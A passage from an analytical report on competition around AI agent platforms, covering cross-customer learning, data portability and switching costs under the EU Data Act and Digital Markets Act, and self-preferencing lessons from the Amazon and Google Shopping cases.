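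The reply is correct about facts specific to one insurer, but those are useful mainly for within-customer learning, which gives no lead over the industry. The general procedures that would help every insurer are the easiest for rivals to acquire, whether by hiring people who know them, looking them up or having a model work them out.

The exception is private information that matters to many firms. Suppose a contractor bills four insurers for the same repair and sends each of them the same photograph. No insurer could detect the fraud from its own files, and neither a retired adjuster nor better reasoning would reveal it. A provider that could compare the insurers' current claims would find it easily. It could also learn what each insurer pays for a new kitchen, or which of them has started to settle faster. If cross-customer knowledge gives anyone a lasting lead over an industry, that lead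 will probably come more from comparisons like these than from skill at handling claims.

The providers' standard contracts would rule out much of this, so the providers would usually need the insurers' consent. The insurers may have good reasons to refuse. In Tong and Manea's model, two competitors that pool their data both become more productive and produce more, which pushes down the price they can charge. If they compete closely enough, each earns more by keeping its data to itself.

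## What a firm can take with it when it changes provider

An insurer may find it hard to leave its agent platform even if the provider has learned nothing from its claims. Suppose the provider honors a contract that forbids all learning, but the insurer's exceptions to its rules are stored in a memory that only this provider's agents can use. The provider then benefits from lock-in, because customers stay who would leave if moving were easier, but it has no informational advantage. Conversely, a provider that has seen where agents fail at a thousand insurers keeps that informational advantage even if any of them could leave within a month with all its files.

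Portability, the ability to take data and settings from one provider and use them with another, mainly reduces lock-in. It weakens the lock-in that comes from within-customer learning, because a rival that receives the insurer's old corrections doesn't have to start from zero. But the insurer only takes a copy of its own material, and the old provider keeps whatever it learned while the insurer was a customer.

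Some of what makes a move expensive can't be put in an export file. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that customers adapt their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one company's products. The insurer's adjusters have learned which of the agents' mistakes to look for, and a new provider's agents will make different ones.

### Which assets move

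The table lists what the insurer has on the platform, roughly from the easiest to move to the hardest.

| Asset | What the insurer can take | What it has to redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation set | Old claims and grading rules, as ordinary files | Automatic graders that rely on the old provider's model |
| Skill files | Text, templates and scripts | Wording that suited the old model, and calls to the old platform's own tools |
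| Connectors | Any that the insurer built on a common standard | Logins, permissions and approval rules |
| Memory | The notes, if the platform exports them as text | The software that finds the right note at the right moment |
| Traces | The log of steps and corrections, usually in the provider's own format | Conversion, and any training based on them |
| Adapted model weights | Nothing, if the provider owns the underlying model | The whole adaptation, on the new model |

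The evaluation set matters most before the move, when the insurer is comparing rival providers. Without one, the insurer may not learn how much worse the new agents are until customers complain.

A memory that the insurer exports as text is easy to read but may not work as well on another platform. A note saying that January claims from one mountain district need no plumber's report means the same to any capable model, but it only helps if the new platform's software retrieves it when an agent opens such a claim. Many systems search their notes using lists of numbers that a model has computed from the text, and another company's model cannot use those numbers. The new provider can compute its own, so the insurer loses little as long as it has the text.

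OpenAI and Anthropic generally show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, so an exported trace may lack the best account of why the agent proposed $4,200. Traces also contain the old provider's outputs, and its ban on using those outputs to develop competing models may stop the insurer from training on the traces. The new agents can still consult them as past cases.

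A fine-tuned model, meaning one that a firm has trained further on its own examples, is the least portable asset. PayPal's head of AI product, Ren Zhang, told Marshall that a company has to repeat the fine-tuning with each new model. PayPal now fine-tunes less, partly for that reason. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep the result and run it with any hosting company, but the fine-tuning still fits only the model it started from.

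### What open formats make portable

The Model Context Protocol standardises how agents communicate with tools. The insurer runs a small program, called a server, in front of its claims database. The server gives any compatible agent a list of available actions, such as looking up a policy, and the information each one requires. The agent sends a request in the standard form and the server returns the result. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the following year. The insurer can therefore connect another provider's agents to the same database without rewriting the connection.

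The protocol doesn't determine how a platform stores memory, what it records in a trace or whose approval a payment needs. So the insurer has to set up approvals again in the new provider's software, and mistakes there can be expensive. It also can't take a connector that the old provider built and runs.

Skills also have an open format. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as a standard that December, and OpenAI and Microsoft have products that can read it. Each skill is a folder built around a text file that gives the skill's name, when to use it and the instructions. The insurer can copy its water-damage skill to another platform in seconds, but the model there may interpret the instructions differently. One model told to "flag unusual invoices" might flag 5% of all invoices and another 20%, and the insurer may have spent months adjusting the wording until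 the first model flagged the right ones.

In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) compares agent platforms to databases. SQL, the standard language for querying a database, works with many companies' products. Oracle added its own language, PL/SQL, which let firms run business logic inside the database. Messer says firms wrote decades of rules in PL/SQL and then had to rewrite all that code if they wanted to leave Oracle.

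The comparison probably overstates the problem for skills and memories. Most are written in ordinary language, which any leading model can read, and the new provider's agents could do much of the rewriting. The comparison fits better where a firm has used the old provider's tools to build the sequence of agents, checks and approvals that a claim goes through. That logic may exist only as settings in that provider's product, as the old rules existed only in PL/SQL.

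### What firms found when they replaced a model

Marshall reports that 47% of respondents to VentureBeat's October 2026 survey said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change of model itself, including 36% who needed more than a month, while 13% found the change almost effortless.

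The new model performed at least as well as the old one for 55% of the companies that switched. The other 45% either saw performance fall and had to rework the application, or went back to the old model. The published figure combines these two groups, so the share that went back is unclear.

Changing agent platforms should usually take more work than changing only the model. The companies in the survey kept their harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can call, but an insurer that moves to another agent platform has to replace the harness too. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, expects results to depend more on the harness than on which of today's leading models a company uses.

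But the survey doesn't show that firms are trapped. Nearly half had replaced a model within a year, and two engineers working for six weeks might cost €40,000, which is small next to what a large insurer spends on claims. The question also covered upgrades to a newer model from the same provider, so a firm that stays still has to do some of this work whenever its provider retires a model. An upgrade is a good time to compare rivals, because the extra cost of leaving is lowest then.

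VentureBeat's survey leaves out the 53% of companies that never tried to switch models. Some were probably happy with the model they had, while others may have expected replacing it to be too much trouble. The survey also did not ask which parts of the application needed rework, so we can't tell from the results how much rework better formats would prevent.

Firms increasingly use models from several companies. Messer puts the share of enterprises that run three or more model families at 81%, up from 68%, though his article is an opinion piece arguing for the use of many models. Such firms have the contracts and experience to move work between providers, which should help them bargain. But a firm may use one model for software and another for claims, and neither can take over the other's job without rebuilding. Marciniak adds that models from different companies may run on the same cloud,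 so a firm with several model suppliers may still depend on one cloud provider.

### When switching pays

Suppose a rival offers the insurer a platform worth €400,000 a year more than its present one, and the insurer expects that lead to last two years. Rebuilding connections, approvals and skills would cost €300,000. The new agents would also lack the corrections the old ones had accumulated. If they got four more claims in every hundred wrong during the first year, they would make 2,000 extra errors on 50,000 claims. At €300 each, those errors would cost the insurer another €600,000.

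If g is the yearly gain, T the number of years it lasts, R the rebuilding cost and L the lost performance, switching pays when

gT > R + L.

The insurer would gain €800,000 by switching but lose €900,000, so it stays with the worse platform. If it could take its memory along and this halved the performance loss, the cost of switching would fall to €600,000. The insurer would then switch and be €200,000 better off.

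Lock-in also affects the price a customer pays even if it never leaves. Without portable memory, the present provider could raise its fee by up to €50,000 a year before the insurer would do better elsewhere. With portable memory, the provider would have to cut its fee by €100,000 a year to keep the insurer. Portability is therefore worth up to €150,000 a year to the insurer even if it stays, provided it can credibly threaten to move.

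The result depends heavily on how long the rival's lead lasts. Over three years the gain would be €1.2 million, and the insurer would switch even if it had to leave its memory behind. But a new leading model arrives every few months, so even two years may be optimistic. A rival could also pay part of the cost of moving. Slightly more than €100,000 would be enough to win the insurer in the original example, and the rival could try to recover the money later, once the insurer is locked in.

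The €600,000 is the least certain of these numbers. The VentureBeat survey suggests that performance often drops after a change of model, but it did not measure the size of the drop. The insurer could get its own estimate by running its evaluation set on the rival's agents twice, once with its exported memory and once without.

### The switching rules in the EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, sets detailed rules on leaving a cloud service. It covers providers with customers in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. The act defines cloud services broadly, as on-demand access to shared computing resources that can grow or shrink with the customer's needs. This includes software and development platforms used over the internet, so it very probably covers hosted agent platforms.

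An insurer can leave as follows.

1. It gives notice, which the contract may set at no more than two months.
2. The provider has 30 days to complete the move, while keeping the service running and giving reasonable help. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider has to justify the delay and may take up to seven months. The insurer can also extend the period once for its own reasons.
3. The insurer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, after which the provider has to erase it.

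A normal move should therefore take at most about three months from the day the insurer gives notice. The erasure duty covers the insurer's data and digital assets. The switching rules don't mention models that a provider may have trained on the data, so they give the insurer no clear way to have those models deleted.

The insurer can take its exportable data: the inputs, outputs and metadata that its use of the service generated or helped to generate. It can also take digital assets that it has a right to use independently of the contract, including applications and settings for security and access. It can't take material protected by the provider's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. The contract has to list every category of data that the customer can export, and every category of data about the service's internal workings that the provider will withhold.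 These exclusions must not impede or delay switching. The insurer can therefore check before it signs whether the exportable categories include memory and traces.

From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. Until then they may charge only what the switch costs them. The ban includes egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out of their systems. If each of the insurer's 50,000 yearly traces takes up 20 megabytes, mostly photographs, a year's traces amount to one terabyte, which would cost about $90 to move at nine cents a gigabyte, a common list price. Almost all of the €900,000 in the example comes from costs that the ban doesn't affect.

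A firm that uses two providers side by side gets less help, because providers may still charge it for the cost of moving data between them.

The Act also requires less of agent platforms than of companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure. An infrastructure provider must take reasonable measures to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", a comparable result from the same input, at its new provider. Other providers, including agent platforms, must offer open interfaces free of charge and follow common EU standards or, where none exist, export the data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format. An agent platform can therefore meet its duty by exporting a well-organised file of memories, even if the next platform's agents use them badly.

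Services custom-built for one customer are exempt from some rules, including the ban on switching charges. The exemption doesn't cover services that a provider offers widely through its catalogue, so OpenAI would probably struggle to claim it for Frontier, even if its engineers adapted the platform heavily for an insurer.

The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), also presumes that a contract term is unfair if it stops a firm from getting a copy of data that the firm provided or generated, from using such data, or from exploiting their value adequately. A European insurer might use this to challenge a ban on using its traces to train its own model, though the provider would reply that the ban protects its technology. The rule helps only firms that tried to negotiate the term and failed.

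### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Osborne Clarke's mark-up shows two changes that matter for software and platform services. The first would exempt services that a provider has largely adapted to one customer from most switching duties if the contract was signed by September 12, 2025, though the rules on charges would still apply. Recent agent platforms such as OpenAI's Frontier would gain little from this, because most of their contracts were signed later.

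The second change would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. The Data Act's introduction already accepts such penalties and its definition of switching charges excludes them, so the amendment would mostly remove doubt. Penalties could still matter more than egress fees. In the switching example, a €200,000 penalty would cancel the insurer's entire gain from moving with its memory.

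None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is likely to settle its own in February 2027. Parliament and the member states then have to negotiate a common text.

### Whether the Act covers traces, memory and adapted weights

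The switching rules do not mention any of these by name, so their status depends on how regulators and courts read the general definitions.

Most of a trace seems to be exportable. The claim file and the adjuster's corrections are inputs, the draft letter is an output, and the record of which tools the agent called and when is metadata from the insurer's use. The model's full reasoning is harder to classify. The insurer's claim helped to generate it, which is a reason to treat it as exportable. But providers hide it partly because competitors could train models on it, and they would argue that it is a trade secret.

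A customer has a strong claim to the memory, because the definition includes data that a customer's use has "cogenerated". The provider's software wrote the note about plumbers' reports, but it did so from the insurer's corrections. The provider could probably withhold its instructions for when to write a note and which notes to combine. The insurer would then have all its exceptions, but its new provider would have to supply its own method of adding to them.

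Adapted weights are probably outside the Act when the provider owns the underlying model. They contain the provider's most valuable secret as well as traces of the insurer's practice, and the insurer has no right to use them once the contract ends. Some methods store the adaptation in a separate, much smaller file. The insurer could argue that its use generated that file, but the file is useless without the model it modifies. The training examples the insurer supplied are its own inputs and should be exportable, so it can repeat the adaptation elsewhere if it pays for the training.

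The Act therefore seems to cover the assets that record the insurer's knowledge in readable form. This is a good reason for a firm to keep its exceptions in text instead of training them into a model someone else owns.

### Data protection and competition law

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to take personal data they have provided to one company and pass it to another. It helps firms very little, because only living individuals have the right and an insurer's rule about plumbers is not personal data. A policyholder could use it to get the claim details she submitted. The right applies only when the company processes the data on the basis of consent or a contract, and regulators' guidance excludes conclusions the company has drawn from the data. An adjuster would have more difficulty getting a copy of her corrections,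 because an employer often has a different legal basis for recording them and they may contain other people's data.

The Digital Markets Act could help firms more. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. A gatekeeper must give business users free, continuous and real-time access to the data that they and their customers generate on its service, and let them authorise another company to receive it. A firm could build up a copy of its data with a second provider while still using the first, whereas the Data Act's rules mostly apply when a firm leaves. The Digital Markets Act also bars gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with them.

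In November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act. Two of them ended on December 8, 2026, when the Commission designated Amazon as a gatekeeper for Amazon Web Services and Microsoft for Azure. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says one reason was that proprietary technical features make switching difficult, and adds that the companies' investments in AI services reinforce their position. Both companies have six months to comply.

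The Commission designated both services even though neither met the Act's numerical thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). It could in principle designate an agent platform the same way, by showing that many businesses depend on it. The third investigation concerns whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks* reports that the Commission is still considering whether the cloud market needs more rules.

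The decisions do not make OpenAI or Anthropic a gatekeeper, so an insurer that buys agents directly from OpenAI would still depend on the Data Act and its contract. An insurer that runs similar agents through Microsoft's AI Foundry, which is part of Azure, may gain new access rights in June 2027, but it is unclear whether the Commission will treat agents' memory as data from the cloud service. The duty seems broad enough to include it, because it also covers services that a gatekeeper provides together with its main one.

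### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has no equivalent of the Data Act's general switching rules. Its Competition and Markets Authority finished a two-year investigation of cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the UK market for cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on each of them, including rules on switching. A separate law from 2025 lets ministers create schemes that require companies in a chosen industry to share customers' data, including business customers' data, at the customers' request. Ministers would need to make specific regulations before such a scheme could help a firm that uses agents.

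In the United States, no general federal law gives a business the right to take its data from a cloud or AI provider. State privacy laws such as California's give portability rights to individuals, so a firm relies on the terms it negotiated. American firms have still benefited from European law. In early 2024, shortly after the Data Act came into force, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers to move their data out, including outside Europe. A provider that builds an export tool for its European customers may also find it easier to offer the tool to everyone.

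### Whether earlier portability rights changed competition

Telephone numbers are the clearest success. Until 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free carrier had to give up its number, which it might have printed on every advertisement. Regulators then made the numbers portable. The economist Brian Viard found in a 2007 paper that AT&T afterwards reduced its margins on contracts that included toll-free services, relative to contracts without them. Customers who stayed with AT&T also benefited, like the insurer in the switching example whose provider has to cut its fee.

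The effect in banking was more gradual. Under a system called open banking, British regulators required the largest banks to let customers share their account data with other companies through a standard interface. Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues found in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* that small businesses used open banking to form new relationships with financial technology lenders. A lender that could see a firm's payments could judge its credit risk without relying on the firm's bank. This case is fairly close to the insurer's, because the data helped a newcomer judge and serve a customer it did not know.

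The GDPR's portability right has had less visible results. Syrmoudis and colleagues (2021) examined 182 online services more than two years after the law took effect. They found no working system for sending data directly between many of them, so users had to download a file from one service and hope that another could import it. The larger services offered more complete exports than their smaller competitors, so the main obstacle was that users had few places to take their data, not that dominant companies offered weak exports.

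The UK's low rate of cloud switching predates the Data Act, and some customers surely stayed because they were satisfied. It is too early to know whether the Act has changed how often firms in the EU switch, since they have had the rights it grants for little more than a year and switching charges have not yet ended.

A telephone number works the same way with any carrier, and any lender can interpret a bank's payment records in the same way. Of an insurer's assets, its connectors come closest to being this portable. Any provider can read the memory its agents have stored, but the insurer can only learn how well another provider's agents use that memory by testing them on its own claims.

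## Self-preferencing and the use of customers' data to compete with them

A firm that could leave its provider within a month can still lose business to it before leaving if the provider sells a competing product. Agent platforms are too new to provide much evidence of this. But Amazon and Google have been accused of competing unfairly with businesses that depend on them for more than a decade, and regulators, courts and economists have examined both companies closely.

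### Telling the practices apart

Suppose a small software firm sells an agent that checks contractors' invoices. The agent runs on a provider's platform, and insurers find it through the platform's app directory. The provider then launches its own invoice checker.

Self-preferencing means that a platform treats its own products better than those of the businesses that depend on it. If the provider puts its own checker at the top of the directory even though customers rate it lower, an outsider can detect this by collecting thousands of search results and comparing the ranking with prices and ratings. The usual remedy is a duty to rank every product by the same rules.

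Rival use of customer data means a provider uses non-public data from its business customers to compete with them. The provider might read the software firm's traces, learn which of its 40 checks catch most of the overbilling, and build only those. Nobody outside the provider could see this. The evidence would be in the provider's access logs, internal messages and employees' memories. A remedy has to keep the data away from the people and software that develop competing products, because equal ranking would not stop the provider from using it.

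The provider's staff could imitate the firm using only public information, for example by reading its website and copying the features that customers praise. This is usually lawful unless it infringes a patent or copyright, and customers often benefit from it. A regulator could stop it only by restricting what the platform may sell.

The software firm loses sales in each case. A product copied from traces may look exactly like one copied from a website, so the existence of a competing product is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

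### What Amazon did with sellers' data

Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal, citing documents and more than 20 former employees, reported that Amazon's staff had used sellers' data to develop own-brand products. In one case an employee looked up sales figures for a car-boot organiser from Fortem, a company in Brooklyn with four employees. Amazon later released similar organisers under its own brand.

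Amazon's policy barred staff from using non-public data about individual sellers, but it allowed them to use totals for products with more than one seller. Fortem made nearly all the sales of its organiser, so the total was nearly the same as Fortem's own sales. Amazon opened an internal investigation. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, told Congress that July that he could not guarantee that nobody had ever broken the policy.

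The European Commission had opened a formal investigation of Amazon in 2019. Its decision closing the case, *Cases AT.40462* (2022), focuses more on software than on employees looking up sellers' data. Algorithms made most of the retail business's decisions about what to sell, what to charge and how much to order, and they used data about independent sellers. Despite Amazon's policy, every employee in the retail and marketplace businesses also had technical access to a central system with data on individual sellers.

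The Commission focused on the "data delta", its term for the information about sellers' listings and sales that Amazon's retail business had and the sellers could not get. This information included revenues, transaction prices, shipments, refunds and the number of visits to each offer. A company selling kettles could see its own figures, while Amazon could see every kettle seller's in real time. The case did not cover bestseller lists and other data that Amazon shared with sellers.

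A shop that introduces a new kettle may order too many, set the wrong price or pick an unreliable supplier. On Amazon's marketplace, independent sellers took these risks first, and Amazon could watch the results. It could then start selling the popular kettles, order the right quantity and approach the best suppliers directly. Each year, it recruited hundreds of successful sellers on each of its European sites to supply Amazon instead of selling directly to shoppers.

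The Commission preliminarily concluded that Amazon used data from a market it dominated, marketplace services, to gain an unfair advantage in another, online retail. The Commission estimated Amazon's share of marketplace services in Germany, France and Spain at 50% or more since at least 2016. In categories such as laptops and household appliances, Amazon typically took between 50% and 90% of the revenue on its site while offering 2% to 15% of the products.

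Those revenue figures fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of the data. A retailer that chose its products from public bestseller lists would also get a lot of its revenue from a few products. The Commission's other case against Amazon, over the Buy Box, suggests a further explanation. The Buy Box was the panel with the purchase button, and it showed one seller's offer. When Amazon competed with another seller for it, Amazon won more than 80% of the time, even against offers with the same price, rating and delivery speed. That advantage would have raised Amazon's revenue even if it had never looked at a seller's data.

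### The 2022 commitments and Amazon's position

The Commission ended both cases on December 20, 2022, by making the commitments Amazon had offered legally binding. It did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law.

Amazon promised that its retail business would not use non-public data from or about independent sellers to compete with them. The promise applies to employees and automated systems, and to own-brand and other goods. It also covers aggregated and anonymised data, which closes the gap in the Fortem case. Amazon must monitor its retail business's access to the data, but it can still store the data and use it to run the marketplace.

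Under its self-preferencing commitments, Amazon has to choose the Buy Box offer by the same criteria for all sellers, and show a second offer when one differs enough from the first in price or delivery. It also has to apply equal conditions for Prime, its paid membership programme with fast delivery, and let Prime sellers choose their own carriers.

An independent trustee monitors the commitments and takes complaints from sellers. If Amazon breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover without having to prove the original abuse, according to the press release in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Antitrust*. The Commission can instead charge 5% of average daily turnover for each day of the breach. On Amazon's 2024 revenue of $638 billion, that would be about $87 million a day.

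Some companies that commented on Amazon's first offer wanted it to separate sellers' data technically from its retail business. The Commission asked only for monitoring of access. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard because it catches misuse after it happens and depends on someone reading the logs. The data commitment runs for five and a half years, until mid-2028, and ends two years before the Prime commitments.

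Amazon disagreed with the Commission's preliminary conclusions and said its practices complied with European law. It noted that independent sellers accounted for around 60% of sales in its store and that their sales were growing twice as fast as its own. These figures are reasonable evidence that Amazon was not driving sellers out in general, but weaker evidence about the bestselling products, which were the Commission's main worry. The UK's competition authority, the CMA, later accepted a similar promise about seller data.

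Amazon's contract with sellers gave it broad rights to their data and exclusive ownership of the records of their transactions. The Commission therefore had to rely on competition law, which required it to show that Amazon was dominant. Agent platforms' business customers usually have contracts that limit the provider's use of their data more strictly than Amazon's did, so they could allege a breach of contract even against a provider with a small market share.

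### The American case against Amazon

In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. The FTC alleges that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and makes them buy its delivery service to qualify for Prime. It also alleges self-preferencing, saying Amazon biased its search results towards its own products over ones it knew were better. The FTC's announcement does not list the use of sellers' data among the alleged tactics, so even a complete FTC victory might not settle whether that practice is legal.

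Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed in 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). He will decide the case without a jury in a Seattle trial due to start on March 29, 2027. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the FTC and the states now estimate that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

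Both sides filed major motions on October 16, 2026, and responded to each other's on November 25. Their replies are due on December 23. The judge's rulings will determine which claims and experts reach trial. The trial date could still move. A California judge has called the planned January start of another trial against Amazon unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether the later trials must move too. In August 2026, the FTC and 22 states also filed a separate suit accusing Amazon of rigging its advertising auctions (Stiffler, 2026, *Amazon accused in new suit filed by FTC and 22 states*).

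### Google Shopping

Google's best-known European case was about ranking. Google showed results from its own price-comparison service in a box with pictures at or near the top of its search page. Rival comparison services could appear only as ordinary links, which Google's algorithms tended to push down. The European Commission found that even the best-placed rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results. It fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's last appeal on September 10, 2024.

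The Court of Justice said that a dominant company does not necessarily break the law by self-preferencing, that is, by treating its own product better than a competitor's. Google's conduct was an abuse because comparison services depended heavily on visitors from Google's search pages and could not effectively replace them, and because Google both promoted its own service and demoted theirs.

Google argued that the Commission should have proved that rivals could not do without access to the box, as it must when a dominant company refuses to deal with a competitor at all. The court disagreed, because the rivals already had access to Google's results and the dispute was over unequal treatment within them. By the same reasoning, a software firm already listed in an agent platform provider's directory might have an easier case than one the provider had never admitted, though it would still have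 to show that the provider was dominant.

The complaint concerned Google's demotion of rival comparison services in its search results, not any use of their confidential sales figures. A ban on using rivals' data would therefore have left them on page four of the results. The Commission examined about 1.7 billion search queries and records of how visitor numbers changed. Some rivals in the UK suddenly lost 85% of their traffic from Google after it demoted them. The Commission required Google to treat rival services and its own equally on its results page, and Google responded by letting rivals bid for places in the shopping box.

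### What happens when a platform enters its customers' markets

Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, studied which products Amazon begins to sell itself. They recorded 163,853 products from independent sellers, in categories such as electronics, toys and sports equipment. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling about 3% of them. It was more likely to choose products that sold well and had good reviews, and less likely to choose ones that took sellers a lot of effort to promote.

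They then compared products that Amazon had begun selling itself with similar ones that it had not. For the products Amazon began selling, shipping became cheaper and demand rose, so shoppers benefited. Independent sellers were more likely to stop offering those products, and they expanded less on Amazon afterwards.

The study cannot show that Amazon exploits its sellers' data, though it is often cited as evidence of this. Zhu and Liu collected information that any visitor to the site could see, including sales ranks and reviews, and Amazon could have used that information to pick the same products. In most cases, Amazon was also reselling an existing product rather than making a copy.

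The threat of a platform entering their market can affect businesses before the platform does anything. In *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019) compared Android apps whose developers had reason to expect a competing product from Google with unaffected apps over time. Developers put less work into the threatened apps and raised their prices, apparently to earn what they could in the time left. Both changes grew once Google entered. But developers also shifted their efforts to new apps and to apps that Google did not threaten. Many of the affected apps had similar functions, so some of the lost work may have been duplication.

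Another study of Google found the opposite effect on innovation. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, followed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. Major updates became 9.6% more likely for photography apps than for comparable apps in other categories. The most likely reason is that the launch drew users' attention to photography apps in general. Larger developers with more varied products gained most, which supports this explanation. A flashlight app loses its purpose once the phone has a flashlight button, but a photo editor can still offer features that Google Photos lacks.

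*Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues, 2022) examined home and kitchen products on Amazon's German site between 2016 and 2021. It found that Amazon's entry had only mild effects on independent sellers, and that the pattern of entry looked more like an effort to make the site attractive to shoppers than an attempt to take over sellers' best ideas. In the Commission's view, Amazon was abusing sellers' data in Germany during this period. Both could be right, since data might help Amazon choose products without doing much measurable damage to the average seller.

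Researchers have found clearer evidence of self-preferencing. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used browser software to record what a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar prices, ratings and delivery. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the boost sellers get by paying for a sponsored position. Shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons the data did not capture, so the ranking could partly reflect demand. The researchers did this study without Amazon's cooperation, which they could not have done for its use of sellers' data.

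### Whether banning the use of data protects innovation

A ban on using customers' data to copy their products can encourage innovation by letting innovators keep more of what they earn, but *Insider Imitation* (Madsen and Vellodi, 2025) shows that it can also discourage innovation. A platform that can't see which products succeed may copy none of them or all of them.

In a simplified version, copying a product costs the platform $150,000 and gives it all the profit. An experimental product has a 10% chance of earning $1 million and otherwise earns $20,000. A platform with access to sales data copies the product only if it succeeds, so the innovator can expect $18,000. Without the data, the platform would expect to earn $118,000 from copying, which is less than copying costs, so it leaves the product alone and the innovator can expect the full $118,000.

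A safer product, such as a slightly better version of an existing one, might have a 70% chance of earning $250,000 and a 30% chance of earning $100,000. A platform with data copies it only if it earns $250,000, which leaves the innovator an expected $30,000. Without data, the platform expects $205,000 from copying, so it copies the product in either case and the innovator gets nothing.

| | Innovator expects if the platform sees the data | If it does not |
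| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental product | $18,000 | $118,000 |
| Safer product | $30,000 | $0 |

A ban on using customers' data therefore helps people with risky ideas and can hurt people who make small improvements. The harm to the second group depends on the platform being willing to copy products without evidence of demand, which is more likely if copying is cheap. AI is making software much cheaper to write, so platforms might increasingly copy their customers' visible products without needing data to choose among them. A ban would then protect fewer innovators.

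In the model, the platform uses data only to choose which product to copy, but on an agent platform a firm's traces can also show how to make the product work. For example, an invoice checker's website may advertise 40 checks without revealing the exceptions that make them accurate. Banning the platform from using traces would therefore make copying itself harder, so the case for a ban is probably stronger for agent platforms than for shops.

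### Whether a platform should sell its own products at all

Separating the businesses would be a simpler remedy because nobody would have to trace how data moved between them. A marketplace could then not sell its own goods, and an agent platform could not sell its own finished applications.

*Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) models a ban on such sales. In the model, the platform's own product limits what an innovative seller can charge, because shoppers have a convenient alternative. If a ban removes that product, independent sellers often gain but consumers pay more. The platform might instead respond by closing its marketplace and selling only its own goods, which would be worse for the sellers too.

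In the model, imitation does reduce sellers' incentive to innovate, and steering shoppers to the platform's own products does weaken price competition. Rules against those practices usually do better than a complete ban, but this result depends on regulators being able to enforce the narrower rules. If they can't tell whether a platform used a seller's data, the choice is between a ban with known drawbacks and a rule that may not work.

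Anderson and Bedre-Defolie reach a less favourable result for platforms in *Hybrid Platform Model*. In their model, a platform with an attractive product of its own charges independent sellers higher fees, because some of the sales they lose go to that product. Some sellers leave and shoppers have less choice, so consumers can be better off if platforms are banned from selling their own products. The disagreement is mostly about whether the platform's product lowers prices more than its fees raise them, which will differ from market to market.

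Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, applies similar reasoning to AI. A provider sells model access to software firms and also offers its own application. It can favour that application by giving the other firms slower service, shorter context limits or fewer features. In the model it does so when

α m s₀ (1 − s₀ + s) > pρη / q.

The left-hand side is what the provider's own application gains. It rises with α, the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, and with m, the profit margin on the provider's application. The market share of the provider's application is s₀, and each rival's is s. The right-hand side is the income from model access that the provider loses when rivals leave. It depends on the price of access p, the chance ρ that a rival uses the platform, how strongly that chance responds to quality (η), and the quality q that rivals receive.

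Easy switching makes η larger, so portability can discourage self-preferencing as well as lock-in. However, Besanson models only one provider and acknowledges that the incentive weakens where software firms can send their requests to another company's AI model. The analysis also assumes that customers notice poor quality, but a firm might find it hard to tell whether a service is slow deliberately or because a data centre is busy.

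### Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act

Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act turns the concern behind the Amazon data case into a general rule. A gatekeeper may not use non-public data that its business users or their customers generate on a designated service to compete with those business users. The ban covers aggregated data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from the users' activity, such as clicks, searches and views. Article 6(5) separately bans self-preferencing in rankings, so the Act also treats the two practices as different problems.

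The rule is much easier to apply than the law the Commission used against Amazon, because the Commission does not have to define a market, prove dominance or show that the conduct could harm competition. It still has to show that the gatekeeper used the data. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2023) expected the Act and Amazon's commitments together to give merchants more choice and make it easier for competitors to challenge Amazon.

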